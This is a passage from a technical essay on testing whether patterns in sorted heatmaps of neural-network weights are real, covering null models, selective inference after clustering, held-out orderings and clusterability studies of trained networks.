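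The rows and columns that form the corner do have larger weights, but it is a mistake to read the corner as a special connection between them. A table of grocery prices in Ojala's dissertation has the same structure. Milk and bread prices have a correlation of 0.93 across ten stores, probably because some stores are expensive in general. Trained networks also have rows with large weights overall, such as the unusually large query and key rows in Ding's models.

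With real weights, the analyst has to estimate aᵢ and bⱼ from the row and column norms. The rescaled shuffle then keeps the norms only approximately, though alternately rescaling the rows and columns a few times can restore them. Flipping the sign of each weight at random is simpler and keeps all norms exactly, but it also leaves every absolute weight in place, so it can test only patterns in the signs.

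Ojala and his colleagues developed more general methods, one of which approximately preserves the whole distribution of values in each row and column. The program starts from the real matrix and makes a chain of many small random changes that respect this constraint. Matrices taken one after another from a single chain would resemble each other, so the program runs the chain backwards from the real matrix to an earlier state, then forwards from that state once for each null matrix. The real matrix is then related to that state in the same way as each null matrix is.

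A null model can also preserve too much of the original structure. For tables of zeros and ones, a common method called swap randomisation keeps all row and column totals. Each swap uses two rows and two columns whose four crossing cells hold ones on one diagonal and zeros on the other, and exchanges the ones with the zeros. No such swap exists in a perfect staircase, where the first row has a single 1 at the left, the second row has two, and so on. Every null matrix is therefore identical to the original and p = 1, even though the staircase is highly ordered.

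### Picking the real heatmap out of a line-up

Buja, Wickham and colleagues developed the line-up protocol, which uses a person's visual judgement instead of a numerical score. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) illustrates it with 19 null plots and one plot of the real data. A viewer tries to pick out the real plot. If it looks no different from the others, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it, which matches the formula above with N = 19 and b = 0.

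For weight heatmaps, the analyst sorts all 20 matrices the same way, draws them at the same size and puts the real one in a random position. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) specifies that the viewer must not have seen the real plot before. This rules out the person who made the heatmap and probably everyone in their research group.

Several viewers provide stronger evidence than one. If five people guess independently among 20 plots, the chance that at least two pick the real one is about 2.3 per cent, and the chance that at least three do is about 0.1 per cent. But people who look at the same plots don't guess independently, because one odd-looking plot may attract them all. If all five had identical taste, the chance that they all pick the real plot would still be 1 in 20. Giving each viewer a fresh set of null plots reduces this problem, though they all still see the same real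 plot.

The real plot should differ from the null plots only in the structure being tested. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) criticises plots that show real data in a different colour from null data, because viewers can then tell them apart by colour alone. Colour scaling can also reveal which heatmap is real, though less obviously. If a trained matrix has one enormous weight and the software fits the colour range to each panel separately, the real heatmap will be paler than the others. Shuffling the matrix entries to make the null panels avoids this when every cell has its own pixel, because all panels then have the same largest and smallest values.

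The main advantage of a line-up is that viewers can detect patterns that nobody thought to turn into a score. However, it does not fix a bad null model. For example, viewers would easily pick the product matrix, with its bright corner, from among 19 entry shuffles.

### Scores that already account for the search

For a single bright block, a formula can replace the null matrices. Shabalin, Weigman and colleagues (2009), in *Finding Large Average Submatrices in High Dimensional Data*, introduced the LAS search together with a score that corrects for the number of blocks it could have found. For a block with k rows, l columns and mean τ in an m by n matrix, the score is

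S = −log[(m choose k)(n choose l)Φ(−τ√(kl))].

The expression in square brackets is the expected number of blocks of that size with a mean of at least τ in standard normal noise, by the same counting argument as before. It is also an upper bound on the probability that the noise contains any such block. The bound holds for every search method because it covers all the blocks the method could choose.

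The table applies the score to a 10 by 10 block in a 512 by 512 matrix.

| Mean of the block | Score S | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 0.0008 |
| 1.5 | 22 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 110 | 10⁻⁴⁸ |

A small increase in a block's brightness takes the evidence from worthless to overwhelming. The limit applies to only one block size, so a search over all 512² combinations of height and width needs a further correction, which lowers S by about 12.5. The block with a mean of 1.4 would then no longer be significant, but the block with a mean of 2 still would be, by a wide margin.

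The score assumes normally distributed values, and Shabalin and colleagues warn that extreme values can produce highly significant blocks with very few rows or columns. In the same matrix, a single weight of 8 standard deviations would score about 22.5, slightly more than 100 weights with a mean of 1.5. Both of their gene-expression datasets had heavy tails, so they replaced each value x with sign(x)·log(1 + |x|), which turns 8 into 2.2. The transformed values closely followed a normal distribution.

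Unequal norms are a separate problem. Shabalin and colleagues first standardised the columns of their data, which would remove bⱼ from the product matrix but leave aᵢ. Rows with large aᵢ would still contain 5 by 5 blocks that score about 29 by chance alone. Anyone who uses this score on weights should standardise the rows as well.

### Paying for the groups in bits

Shabalin and colleagues connect their score to the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data. A bright block shortens the description of the weights, but the complete description must also include a list of the block's rows and columns.

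Network scientists use the same principle to decide how many groups a network has. In a stochastic block model, the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. *20 years of network community detection* (Fortunato and Newman, 2022) describes a version that selects groups by description length.

The random graph that Guimerà and colleagues analysed, with 200 nodes and about 400 links, shows how this works. A simple code tests its seven false groups, which have about 36 internal links each:

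- Without groups, the description has to say which 400 of the 19,900 pairs of nodes have a link. This takes about 2,820 bits.
- With groups, it can list the 252 links inside groups and the 148 links between groups separately. This takes about 2,430 bits, a saving of 390.
- But it must then also say which group each node belongs to, which costs about 530 bits.

Describing the groups takes more bits than it saves, so the method correctly returns a single group. If each group had 50 internal links instead of 36, the saving would be about 820 bits and the method would accept all seven groups.

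Fortunato and Newman note that the penalty can make methods based on block models overlook small groups in large networks, although a nested hierarchy of groups reduces the problem. A plain block model would also divide the product matrix into strong and weak units, because it has no other way to describe differences in strength. Fortunato and Newman mention a degree-corrected version, which allows nodes in the same group to have different numbers of links.

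Fitting a model without such a penalty is just another way to sort. *Finding community structure using the ordered random graph model* (Ochi and Kawamoto, 2023) describes a method that looks for the order and the region around the diagonal that make a network most probable, assuming links are denser inside the region. The method displays communities more clearly than two older algorithms. It will also find a best order and region for a random network, so its pictures need sorted null panels like any others.

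### Testing a given order

To test whether a given order, such as the stored order of a layer's units, is informative, the analyst keeps the matrix the same and compares that order's score with the scores of random orders.

*Are your Items in Order?* (Tatti, 2019) develops such a test for the columns of a table of zeros and ones. An order is good if each column depends only on columns near it. The score rewards fit to the data and penalises each parameter. Suppose a table has five columns, and each column after the first is a noisy copy of the one before. In the right order, the model needs 9 parameters. In the order 1, 4, 3, 5, 2, it needs 31, because a model that links columns 1 and 2 has to include all the columns between them.

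Tatti's measure is the share of random orders that score better than the given one, so 0 is excellent and 0.5 is ordinary. An order chosen to fit the same data would get close to 0 even if the columns had no real order, so Tatti found each order on one half of the rows and scored it on the other. He tested four spectral methods on artificial tables with 20 columns:

| Structure of the table | Two methods based on co-occurrence | Two methods based on mutual information |
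|---|---|---|
| Independent columns | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| Two clusters of rows | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| Each column tends to copy the last | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Each column tends to reverse the last | 0.98, 0.9 | 0, 0 |

The second row shows that a table's columns can be strongly related even when no order of them is better than any other. All the columns in that table tend to be 1 in one cluster and 0 in the other. The last row shows that a method can miss a real order if its measure of similarity ignores negative relationships. About half the values in a weight matrix are often negative, so one failed attempt to find an order is not proof that none exists.

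Archaeologists need a similar test before they treat a seriation as a chronology. Along the correct sequence, the share of each type of object should rise and fall only once. Porčić (2013), in *The goodness of fit and statistical significance of seriation solutions*, counts the peaks in the sorted table and compares the total with those from randomised tables. The method detected a significant sequence in archaeological data of known date order and none in a dataset without a chronology. Few weight matrices have a known order to check a test against, so it is harder to tell whether a test that finds no order could have detected one.

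### What to print with the heatmap

A reader cannot judge a sorted heatmap without knowing how it was made. The caption should include the ordering method, the distance measure, the colour range and, if the method is clustering, the linkage rule. It should also indicate whether the software averaged several cells into one pixel. All panels should use the same colour range and number of pixels.

Two extra panels are worth the space. The unsorted matrix shows what the sorting changed and may reveal storage boundaries. A sorted null matrix shows how much structure the method produces by itself. The null panel should be a random draw, because an author who picks it by eye can always find a dull one. A complete caption might read:

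> The left panel shows the matrix in stored order, the centre panel shows it sorted, and the right panel shows a randomly chosen norm-preserving shuffle sorted in the same way. Sorting orders rows and columns separately by average linkage with optimal leaf ordering, using 1 minus correlation as the distance. All panels use a colour scale from −3 to 3 standard deviations and one pixel per cell. Block contrast is 0.21 for the sorted matrix and 0.13 ± 0.01 for 999 sorted shuffles (p = 0.001).

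The authors should also say how many matrices they examined before choosing this one. If they examined 200 and printed the most striking, a p-value of 0.001 is much weaker evidence than it seems, because 200 matrices without any structure have about an 18 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

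## Can an order be fixed on one set of numbers and checked on another?

An analyst can fix an order using one set of numbers and then use it to display or test another. If the two sets are independent, the order is no better than a random one for the second set, so a pattern that appears there needs no correction for the sorting. This is simpler than sorting hundreds of null matrices, but it is hard to find a second set of numbers that describes the same units and was not used to sort them.

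### Testing groups on the data that formed them

Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, show what happens without a second set of numbers. They drew 200 values from one normal distribution, divided them into two clusters with Ward's linkage, and compared the cluster means with a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means. Over 2,000 repetitions, the p-values were too small. Clustering had put the high values in one group and the low values in the other, so the means were bound to differ. If the split falls exactly in the middle, the means are about 1.6 standard deviations apart and the t-statistic is about 19, well above the value of 2 that usually counts as significant.

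The same thing happens with real data. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2022) clustered 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, into three groups by the activity of 500 genes. They then compared each pair of clusters with a Wald test, which compares the distance between two cluster means with the distance expected by chance for groups chosen in advance. All three p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, although the cells had no known subtypes.

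### Why splitting the observations fails

Clustering half of the observations and testing the other half can still give far too many small p-values. Gao and colleagues showed this on pure noise. They clustered the training half, assigned each observation in the test half to a cluster according to its three nearest neighbours in the training half, and then ran the Wald test on the test half.

The procedure fails because it uses the test values to assign the test observations to groups, even though the boundary between the groups comes from the training data. If the training half of one-dimensional noise splits at zero, every test observation above zero joins the upper group and every one below joins the lower group, so the means of the test groups also differ by about 1.6 standard deviations.

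A weight matrix allows a different split, because each row represents the same hidden unit in every column. An analyst can cluster the rows using half of the columns, then test the groups on the other half, which wasn't used to form them. This works if all the weights are independent. But in a trained image network, neighbouring pixels often have similar weights. If alternate pixels go into different halves, a chance grouping in one half will probably reappear in the other.

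### Conditioning on the clustering

Gao and colleagues instead use all the data for both steps and compare the result only with datasets that would have produced the same two clusters. Their p-value is the proportion of these datasets in which the cluster means would be at least as far apart as the observed ones if the true means were equal.

To calculate it, they move the two clusters closer together or farther apart along the line between their means and leave everything else in place. At each distance, they check whether the clustering algorithm would still return the same clusters. In one of their examples, the observed distance is 4 and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8, so the test compares 4 only with distances in that range.

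Suppose there are two clusters of ten observations each, with two features that each have a variance of 1. If the groups had been chosen in advance, the probability that chance would put their means more than t apart would be e^(−t²/0.4). Suppose also that the observed distance is 2.5, and that the clustering would return the same clusters only if the distance were above 2.3. The ordinary p-value is e^(−2.5²/0.4), or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The p-value conditional on getting these clusters is e^(−(2.5² − 2.3²)/0.4), or about 0.09.

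On the T cells, the conditional p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. On a mixture of three real cell types, they were all below 10⁻²⁷, so the test can detect groups that exist. But it can also miss them. When Gao and colleagues clustered penguins by bill and flipper length, three pairs of clusters from different species looked clearly separate but had p-values between 0.07 and 0.71. The test had little power there because the observed distances between clusters were close to the smallest at which the clustering would still have produced the same clusters.

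### A p-value for every merge in the tree

A cluster heatmap usually shows a whole tree, and a reader may want to know which of its branches are real. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, test every merge by adding randomness to the clustering. Their version picks each pair to merge at random instead of always merging the closest pair. The probability of picking a pair is proportional to e^(−d/τ), where d is the distance between the two clusters and τ controls the randomness. In most of their experiments, τ is a tenth of the mean distance of all possible merges at that step. If the mean distance is 10, τ is 1, and a pair at distance 2 is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely to merge as a pair at distance 5.

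Because each merge now has a known probability, the method can calculate how likely the same sequence of merges would have been if the two clusters had been closer together or further apart. It uses this to correct the usual F-test, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. The correction works for any linkage rule and does not require a known variance.

The analyst works up the tree and stops at the first merge that joins two significantly different clusters. To limit the overall error rate, the procedure divides a 5 per cent allowance among the merges. Wu and colleagues tested it on 2,000 noise datasets of 30 observations each. It found more than one cluster in 0.55 per cent of them, compared with 60.8 per cent when they used uncorrected p-values. However, the procedure can miss real groups. On the penguin data it chose two clusters, although there were three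 species.

The method assumes that the rows are independent and normally distributed, and that the columns are uncorrelated and share one variance. Trained weights are unlikely to meet these conditions. Hidden units learn from the same errors, some sending units have much larger weights than others, and weights from neighbouring pixels are often correlated. Suppose each unit's 100 weights consist of ten different values, each repeated ten times. The F-statistic then varies as if there were only ten weights. For large groups chosen in advance, a test with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent would give a false positive about 26 per cent of the time. Correcting for the clustering does not solve this, because the correction starts from the same F distribution.

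Wu and colleagues also describe a test for correlated columns, but it requires their covariances. Gao and colleagues estimated these from 9,303 T cells left out of the clustering. A single trained layer has no spare units for this estimate, though networks trained from other random starts could supply some.

### Sorting by incoming weights and looking at outgoing ones

Neural networks allow a simpler check, because every hidden unit has incoming and outgoing weights. An analyst can order the units by their rows in the incoming matrix and apply the same order to their columns in the outgoing matrix. If the two matrices are independent noise, no pattern carries over, however thoroughly the analyst searched for the order.

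The table shows two small networks, each with one input, eight hidden units and one output. They have the same incoming weights and the same eight outgoing values, but the outgoing values belong to different units in each network. The rows are sorted by incoming weight, with the first four units in one group and the last four in another.

| Unit | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight, network 1 | Outgoing weight, network 2 |
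|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| 6 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 4 | −1.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

There are 35 ways to divide eight units into two groups of four. If the units are sorted by incoming weight and split in the middle, the mean weights of the two groups differ by 1.2, the largest gap of all 35 divisions. Splitting any eight sorted numbers this way gives the largest possible gap, so that ranking is not evidence of structure in the weights.

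The outgoing weights were not used to form the groups, so their gap can be tested in the ordinary way. In network 1 the gap is 0.20, and 25 of the 35 divisions have a gap at least that large, so p = 0.71. In network 2 it is 1.15, which no other division reaches, so p = 1/35, or about 0.03. Larger layers allow much smaller p-values.

The next layer's units, which form the other axis of the outgoing matrix, need a fixed order too. Suppose the incoming and outgoing matrices are both pure noise. If the analyst sorts the hidden units by the incoming matrix and keeps the next layer's units in their stored order, the outgoing matrix has an expected checkerboard contrast of 0. But if the analyst also sorts the next layer's units to bring out a pattern, a false checkerboard appears, because sorting one axis is enough to create it.

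In a classifier's last matrix, the class labels provide a fixed order. In a deeper network, the next layer's units can be ordered by their outgoing weights. The middle matrix's columns are then ordered by the matrix before it and its rows by the matrix after it, so its own values affect neither order.

Within a single recurrent matrix, an order fixed on the rows can't be checked independently on the columns. The cell (i, j) is both an incoming weight for unit i and an outgoing weight for unit j, so sorting by rows already uses the values in the columns. The order can come from the separate input weights instead.

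### When only the brightness carries over

Training can make a unit's incoming and outgoing weights grow together. For ReLU units, this follows from the rescaling described earlier, which multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divides its outgoing weights by c. Write w for the list of incoming weights and bias, v for the outgoing weights, and L for the training error. Rescaling leaves L unchanged, so its derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1, this gives

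w · ∂L/∂w = v · ∂L/∂v.

In gradient descent with very small steps, the squared norm of a unit's incoming weights w changes at a rate of −2w · ∂L/∂w, and that of its outgoing weights v at a rate of −2v · ∂L/∂v. The two rates are equal, so the difference between the squared norms stays constant. If a unit starts with an incoming norm of 1 and an outgoing norm of 0.5, and the incoming norm grows to 3, the outgoing norm must grow to √(0.25 + 8) ≈ 2.9. With larger steps or other optimisers, this rule holds only approximately, but the two norms can still be strongly linked, as they were in Ding's small language models, which use a different activation function.

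Sorting the units by the brightness of their incoming weights often produces a brightness gradient in the outgoing matrix, even if the units form no functional groups. Dividing each unit's incoming and outgoing weights by their norms before sorting removes this effect.

A pattern that remains after this step shows that units with similar incoming weights also tend to have similar outgoing weights. That is more informative, but training can produce it even when the units vary smoothly from one extreme to the other instead of forming separate groups. The error signal reaches a hidden unit through its outgoing weights, so two units with the same outgoing weights receive the same update to their incoming weights on any example that activates both.

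### Sorting on even trials and displaying odd ones

Neuroscientists can hold out data more easily, because they record the same cells over many trials. They can sort the cells by when each one's average activity peaks in the even-numbered trials, and draw the heatmap from the odd-numbered trials. If the data are pure noise, the even trials still show the false diagonal ridge that sorting by peak produces. The odd trials average about 0 along that diagonal, even if the researchers smooth each cell's activity over time.

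In *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, Gonzalo Cogno, Obenhaus and colleagues (2023) recorded hundreds of cells at once while mice ran or rested on a wheel in darkness, with no trials to split. After sorting, the cells appeared to fire one after another in long sequences that repeated every few tens of seconds to minutes. The sequences were not evident in unsorted data, or in shuffled data sorted by the same method. They were still apparent when the researchers sorted the cells using only subsets of the data.

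The subsets matter because slow rhythms can look like a sequence. If each cell had its own independent rhythm, sorting the cells by phase would produce diagonal bands for a while, but cells with slightly different periods would drift out of phase. After 20 minutes, a cell with a 126-second period would be half a cycle behind one with a 120-second period. An order fixed on the start of the recording would then no longer produce those bands at the end. The strongest check therefore displays only data that the sorting did not use.

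Gonzalo Cogno and colleagues found repeating sequences in 15 of 27 sessions in the entorhinal cortex, but in none of 19 sessions in the visual cortex and none of 25 in the parasubiculum, which is next to the entorhinal cortex. Some cells in the visual cortex and parasubiculum also had slow rhythms, so sorting slowly varying cells was not enough to produce the sequences.

### Rastermap and sorting for display

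Stringer, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Rastermap*, describe a program for exploring recordings of up to tens of thousands of cells. It sorts the cells in four steps:

1. Group the cells by their activity, typically into 100 clusters.
2. Measure how similar each cluster's activity is to that of every other cluster at the same time or slightly later.
3. Rearrange the clusters until the table of similarities looks as much as possible like a target table, in which similarity fades with distance and is especially high between neighbours.
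4. Assign each cell to the position along this order that best matches its activity.

For large recordings, the program then averages neighbouring cells, for example in groups of 50, and draws each group as one row. This makes faint patterns, whether real or false, easier to see, as shrinking a heatmap does.

The researchers usually compute the order from the full recording and display that same recording, so the picture cannot test the order. They present the program as a first step, warn that visualisations can mislead, and say that patterns found this way need quantitative analysis.

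In one of their own follow-ups, for example, they sorted the trials of a mouse experiment by neural activity and found slow reactions at both ends of the order. One end contained mostly early trials from the session, and the other mostly late ones. The sorted order has no natural direction, so they flipped it whenever its first ten trials came later in the session, on average, than its last ten. Flipping alone would create a slight trend, so they applied the same rule to shuffled orders for comparison.

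Stringer and colleagues also used Rastermap on artificial networks trained to play Atari games. In Pong, it found sequences of units that repeated with each volley, and it separated activity while the ball moved right from activity while it moved left. An analyst could easily run a held-out check here by fixing the order on one game, having the network play a second, and displaying the second game's activity in that order.

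The same order could be used to sort a weight heatmap. A unit's activity depends on its incoming weights, so only the outgoing matrix would be held out. Even if that matrix showed no pattern, the units could still be organised. When Stringer and colleagues sorted the responses of AlexNet, an image network, to 5,000 photographs, the result looked disorganised. They explain that units which differ in several ways at once, such as preferred position, angle and level of detail, do not fit along one line.

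### Repeating the result with other training seeds

A researcher can also train the network again with a different seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. If the same groups appear each time, they are unlikely to be an accident of one starting point. But the researcher has to match the units of the networks before applying one network's order to another.

Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, trained ten networks with different seeds on each of 35 periods of Reddit posts and 56 periods of Yelp reviews. Guan aligned the ten networks from each period to a common average using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the best total score. Units were compared by their incoming and outgoing weights together. This is sensible for detecting changes in the data from changes in the weights, which was Guan's purpose, but neither set of weights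 could then be used to check a heatmap, because both had helped to match the units.

Guan also fitted a model of these changes to nine seeds at a time and tested it on the tenth. The tenth seed was not fully held out, because its network had already contributed to the common average and to the principal components used to compress the weights. This does not affect Guan's measure of how well each classifier performs on data from other periods, because that measure does not depend on the order of the hidden units.

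Matching can make a false pattern appear to replicate. For example, two unrelated networks might have incoming matrices of 100 by 100 noise, with the same inputs as columns. Sorting the first matrix produces a false checkerboard with a contrast of about 0.127. The simple matching described earlier then pairs each unit in the first network with a similar unit in the second, and the paired units have a similarity about 2.1 standard deviations above average. Each row in the second network therefore contains a copy of its matched row in the first, about 21 per cent as strong. When the order is copied across, the second matrix has a contrast of about 0.21 · 0.127 ≈ 0.027, which is 2.7 standard deviations from zero.

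The effect is larger when a layer has many units and few inputs. With 512 units and two inputs, nearly every unit would have a close match in the other network by chance, and the false pattern would replicate almost perfectly.

A safer check uses different weights for matching and for display:

1. Match the units of the two networks by their incoming weights, using cosine similarity so that large units do not match merely because they are large.
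2. Order the units by the first network's outgoing weights.
3. Display the second network's outgoing weights in that order, with fixed labels such as classes on the other axis.

If each network's incoming and outgoing weights are independent noise, matching units by their incoming weights gives no information about their outgoing weights, and no pattern carries over. If the norms of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are linked, they can still produce a shared brightness gradient, so the outgoing weights need to be divided by their norms here too. The two networks also share their training data and architecture, and either can produce the same pattern in both. For example, stripes caused by the blank border of digit images will appear for every seed.

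## What have these tests found in trained networks?

Many trained networks contain groups of units that connect more strongly to one another than to the rest, and these groups are clearer than those in shuffled copies of the same weights. The difference is usually small and depends on the architecture and training method. The best evidence that an order of hidden units can reflect how a network works comes from a much narrower case, small networks that learn modular addition.

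### Turning a network into a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test that later studies reuse. The test treats the whole network as a graph in which every unit is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs, and the absolute weight between two units is the strength of their link. In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels, and the strength of a link is the sum of the absolute weights in the kernel that connects them. The graph leaves out the signs of the weights and the biases.

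They score a division of the nodes into k groups X₁, …, Xₖ by its normalised cut,

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ).

Here W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total strength of the links between group i and the rest of the network, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the link strengths of every unit in the group. Each term is the share of a group's link strength that goes to units outside the group, so a low score means the groups are well separated.

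In the six-unit layer used earlier, leaving out self-connections, units 1, 4 and 6 have a total strength of 39, units 2, 3 and 5 have a total of 35, and a single link of strength 1 joins the two groups. The n-cut for this split is 1/39 + 1/35 ≈ 0.05. Splitting the layer into units 1, 5 and 6 and units 2, 3 and 4 instead gives 26/42 + 26/32 ≈ 1.43.

Finding the best division of a large network would take too long, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering. They compute the 12 eigenvectors of D⁻¹L with the smallest eigenvalues, where L is the graph Laplacian and D is the diagonal matrix of row sums. These eigenvectors give each unit 12 coordinates, which k-means uses to divide the units into 12 groups.

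Twelve random groups of equal strength would score about 11, because 11/12 of each group's link strength would go to other groups. Untrained fully connected networks score between 10.2 and 10.4, because the clustering exploits chance patterns and the fact that only adjacent layers are connected. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each trained network with 50 copies in which the entries of each weight matrix are shuffled, and they cluster each copy afresh. A network that scores lower than all 50 copies has a p-value of about 0.02.

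### Which networks beat their shuffles

An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups and 320 shuffles. The researchers trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and pruned 90 per cent of the weights. All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST were more clusterable than all their shuffles, as were 7 of 10 trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, only 1 of 10 was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and 5 were less clusterable than all of theirs. The CIFAR-10 networks had also learned their task poorly, with a test accuracy of 42 per cent.

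Training with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step, gave stronger results. All the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks and 9 of the 10 CIFAR-10 networks then scored better than their shuffled versions.

The 2021 version replaced these experiments and covered more architectures. The table gives some of its results, with each row averaged over five networks. L₁ regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights during training, which pushes most weights towards zero. VGG is a larger convolutional network.

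| Network and data | Training | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | L₁ and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Standard | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
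| Small convolutional, MNIST | Pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Pruning lowers the n-cut of the fully connected networks by more than 1, but it lowers the n-cut of their shuffles by nearly as much, because a sparse graph is easier to divide. Pruning alone widens the gap between them only from 0.14 to 0.30, while dropout and pruning together widen it to 0.90. Dividing these gaps by 12, the number of groups, shows that the average share of a group's link strength that leaves the group is about 1 percentage point lower in the standard network than in its shuffles, and about 7.5 points lower with dropout and pruning.

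Filan and colleagues also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth had a lower n-cut than 99, but some of the margins were tiny. ResNet-50 scored 4.13 and its shuffles averaged 4.19, a difference of half a percentage point per group. The shuffles varied so little that this is overwhelming evidence against the null model, but the difference is too small to notice in a heatmap. Inception-V3's n-cut of 2.91 is low enough to look very modular, but this is almost entirely due to its branching architecture, as its shuffles scored 2.94.

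The results also depend on the number of groups. Those with 4, 7 and 10 groups resembled those with 12, but with two groups no network trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST was significantly clusterable.

To see where the groups come from, the researchers squeezed two digits side by side into each image. In one dataset, both digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The second task should favour separate groups of units for the left and right halves. After pruning, networks trained on it scored 0.72 below their shuffles, compared with 0.11 for the first task. When the halves were pictures of clothing, the difference between the tasks nearly disappeared (0.41 and 0.35). Contrary to a related prediction, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines were no more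 clusterable than networks trained on the lines alone.

Networks that could not learn 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffles. Networks that memorised 3,000 such images were all more clusterable than their shuffles when trained without dropout. Gradient descent therefore produced groups only when the networks fit the data. Blank borders and similar neighbouring pixels cannot be the only cause, since random images have neither.

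### Could unequal units explain part of the result?

Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix evens out the strengths of the units, so a trained network could score better than its shuffled versions even if it has no selective groups.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and all weights of about the same size, the hidden units can be divided at random into two halves. If the links between the inputs and each half have a total strength of 1, and the links between each half and the outputs also total 1, then grouping the inputs with the first half and the outputs with the second gives an n-cut of 2/4 + 2/4 = 1, which is no better than random groups.

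If we multiply the first half's incoming weights and biases by 3, divide its outgoing weights by 3, and do the opposite for the second half, the network still computes the same function, but the n-cut of this division falls to 0.67/6.67 + 0.67/6.67 = 0.2. Shuffling each matrix brings it back to about 1. The network would therefore easily pass a test against its shuffled versions, even though its units do not connect selectively to particular partners.

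Filan and colleagues recognise the problem. When they trained networks to be clusterable, they rescaled every hidden unit after each step so that its incoming weights and bias had a norm of √2, but their main comparisons use the trained weights without this rescaling. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as extreme as this example, because it tends to make a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights grow together. A milder effect could still explain some of the small gaps.

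Unequal units can also make a trained network look less clusterable than its shuffles. If a few strong units share most of the large weights, those weights form one connected group that is hard to split. Shuffling scatters them, so that a large weight often joins two otherwise weak units. Such a pair is nearly isolated, and separating it from the rest of the network cuts very little weight. This probably explains why the shuffles of the L₁ networks score only 2.72.

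Another comparison suggests that unequal strength is not the whole explanation. For some pruned networks, Filan and colleagues left the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights, so each unit kept its number of connections and therefore much of its relative strength. The networks shuffled this way were more clusterable than those shuffled in the ordinary way, but less clusterable than the trained networks. The study does not include a norm-preserving shuffle, which would be a more direct test.

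### What happens when the groups are removed

A group of strongly connected units may not have a specific function. The 2020 version tested this by dividing a Fashion-MNIST network into ten groups and disabling each group's units one layer at a time. The researchers set the units' incoming weights to zero and measured the drop in accuracy, then did the same for 100 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer.

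The researchers called a set important if it made up at least 5 per cent of its layer and removing it lowered accuracy by more than 1 percentage point and by more than removing any of the 100 random sets did. Some sets met all three conditions, but many others were very small or had a statistically clear effect of less than 1 point.

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) extended this to a range of image networks, comparing each group with 19 random sets. The groups were among the most damaging sets to remove more often than expected by chance, but they were not always more damaging on average. This can happen when a few groups matter a great deal and many others matter less than random sets do. Units in the same group also tended to respond to similar image features, but not to the same class.

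The random sets in both studies match the groups in size and layer but not in strength. Removing a set of units with large weights would probably do more damage whether or not those units work together, so random sets matched for strength would make a fairer comparison.

### Sorting by frequency in modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units on 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers below 113. It soon memorised those pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it also learned to add the others. The researchers worked out how it does this:

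1. The network turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113 and represents it by its sine and cosine, for a few frequencies k.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these values to obtain the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. The output layer scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the frequencies. Every cosine reaches its maximum at the right answer, while at other answers they tend to cancel.

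This network relies on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues found that a single frequency describes the activity of most hidden units well. A heatmap with one row per unit and one column per frequency would therefore show five blocks if its rows were sorted by each unit's strongest frequency.

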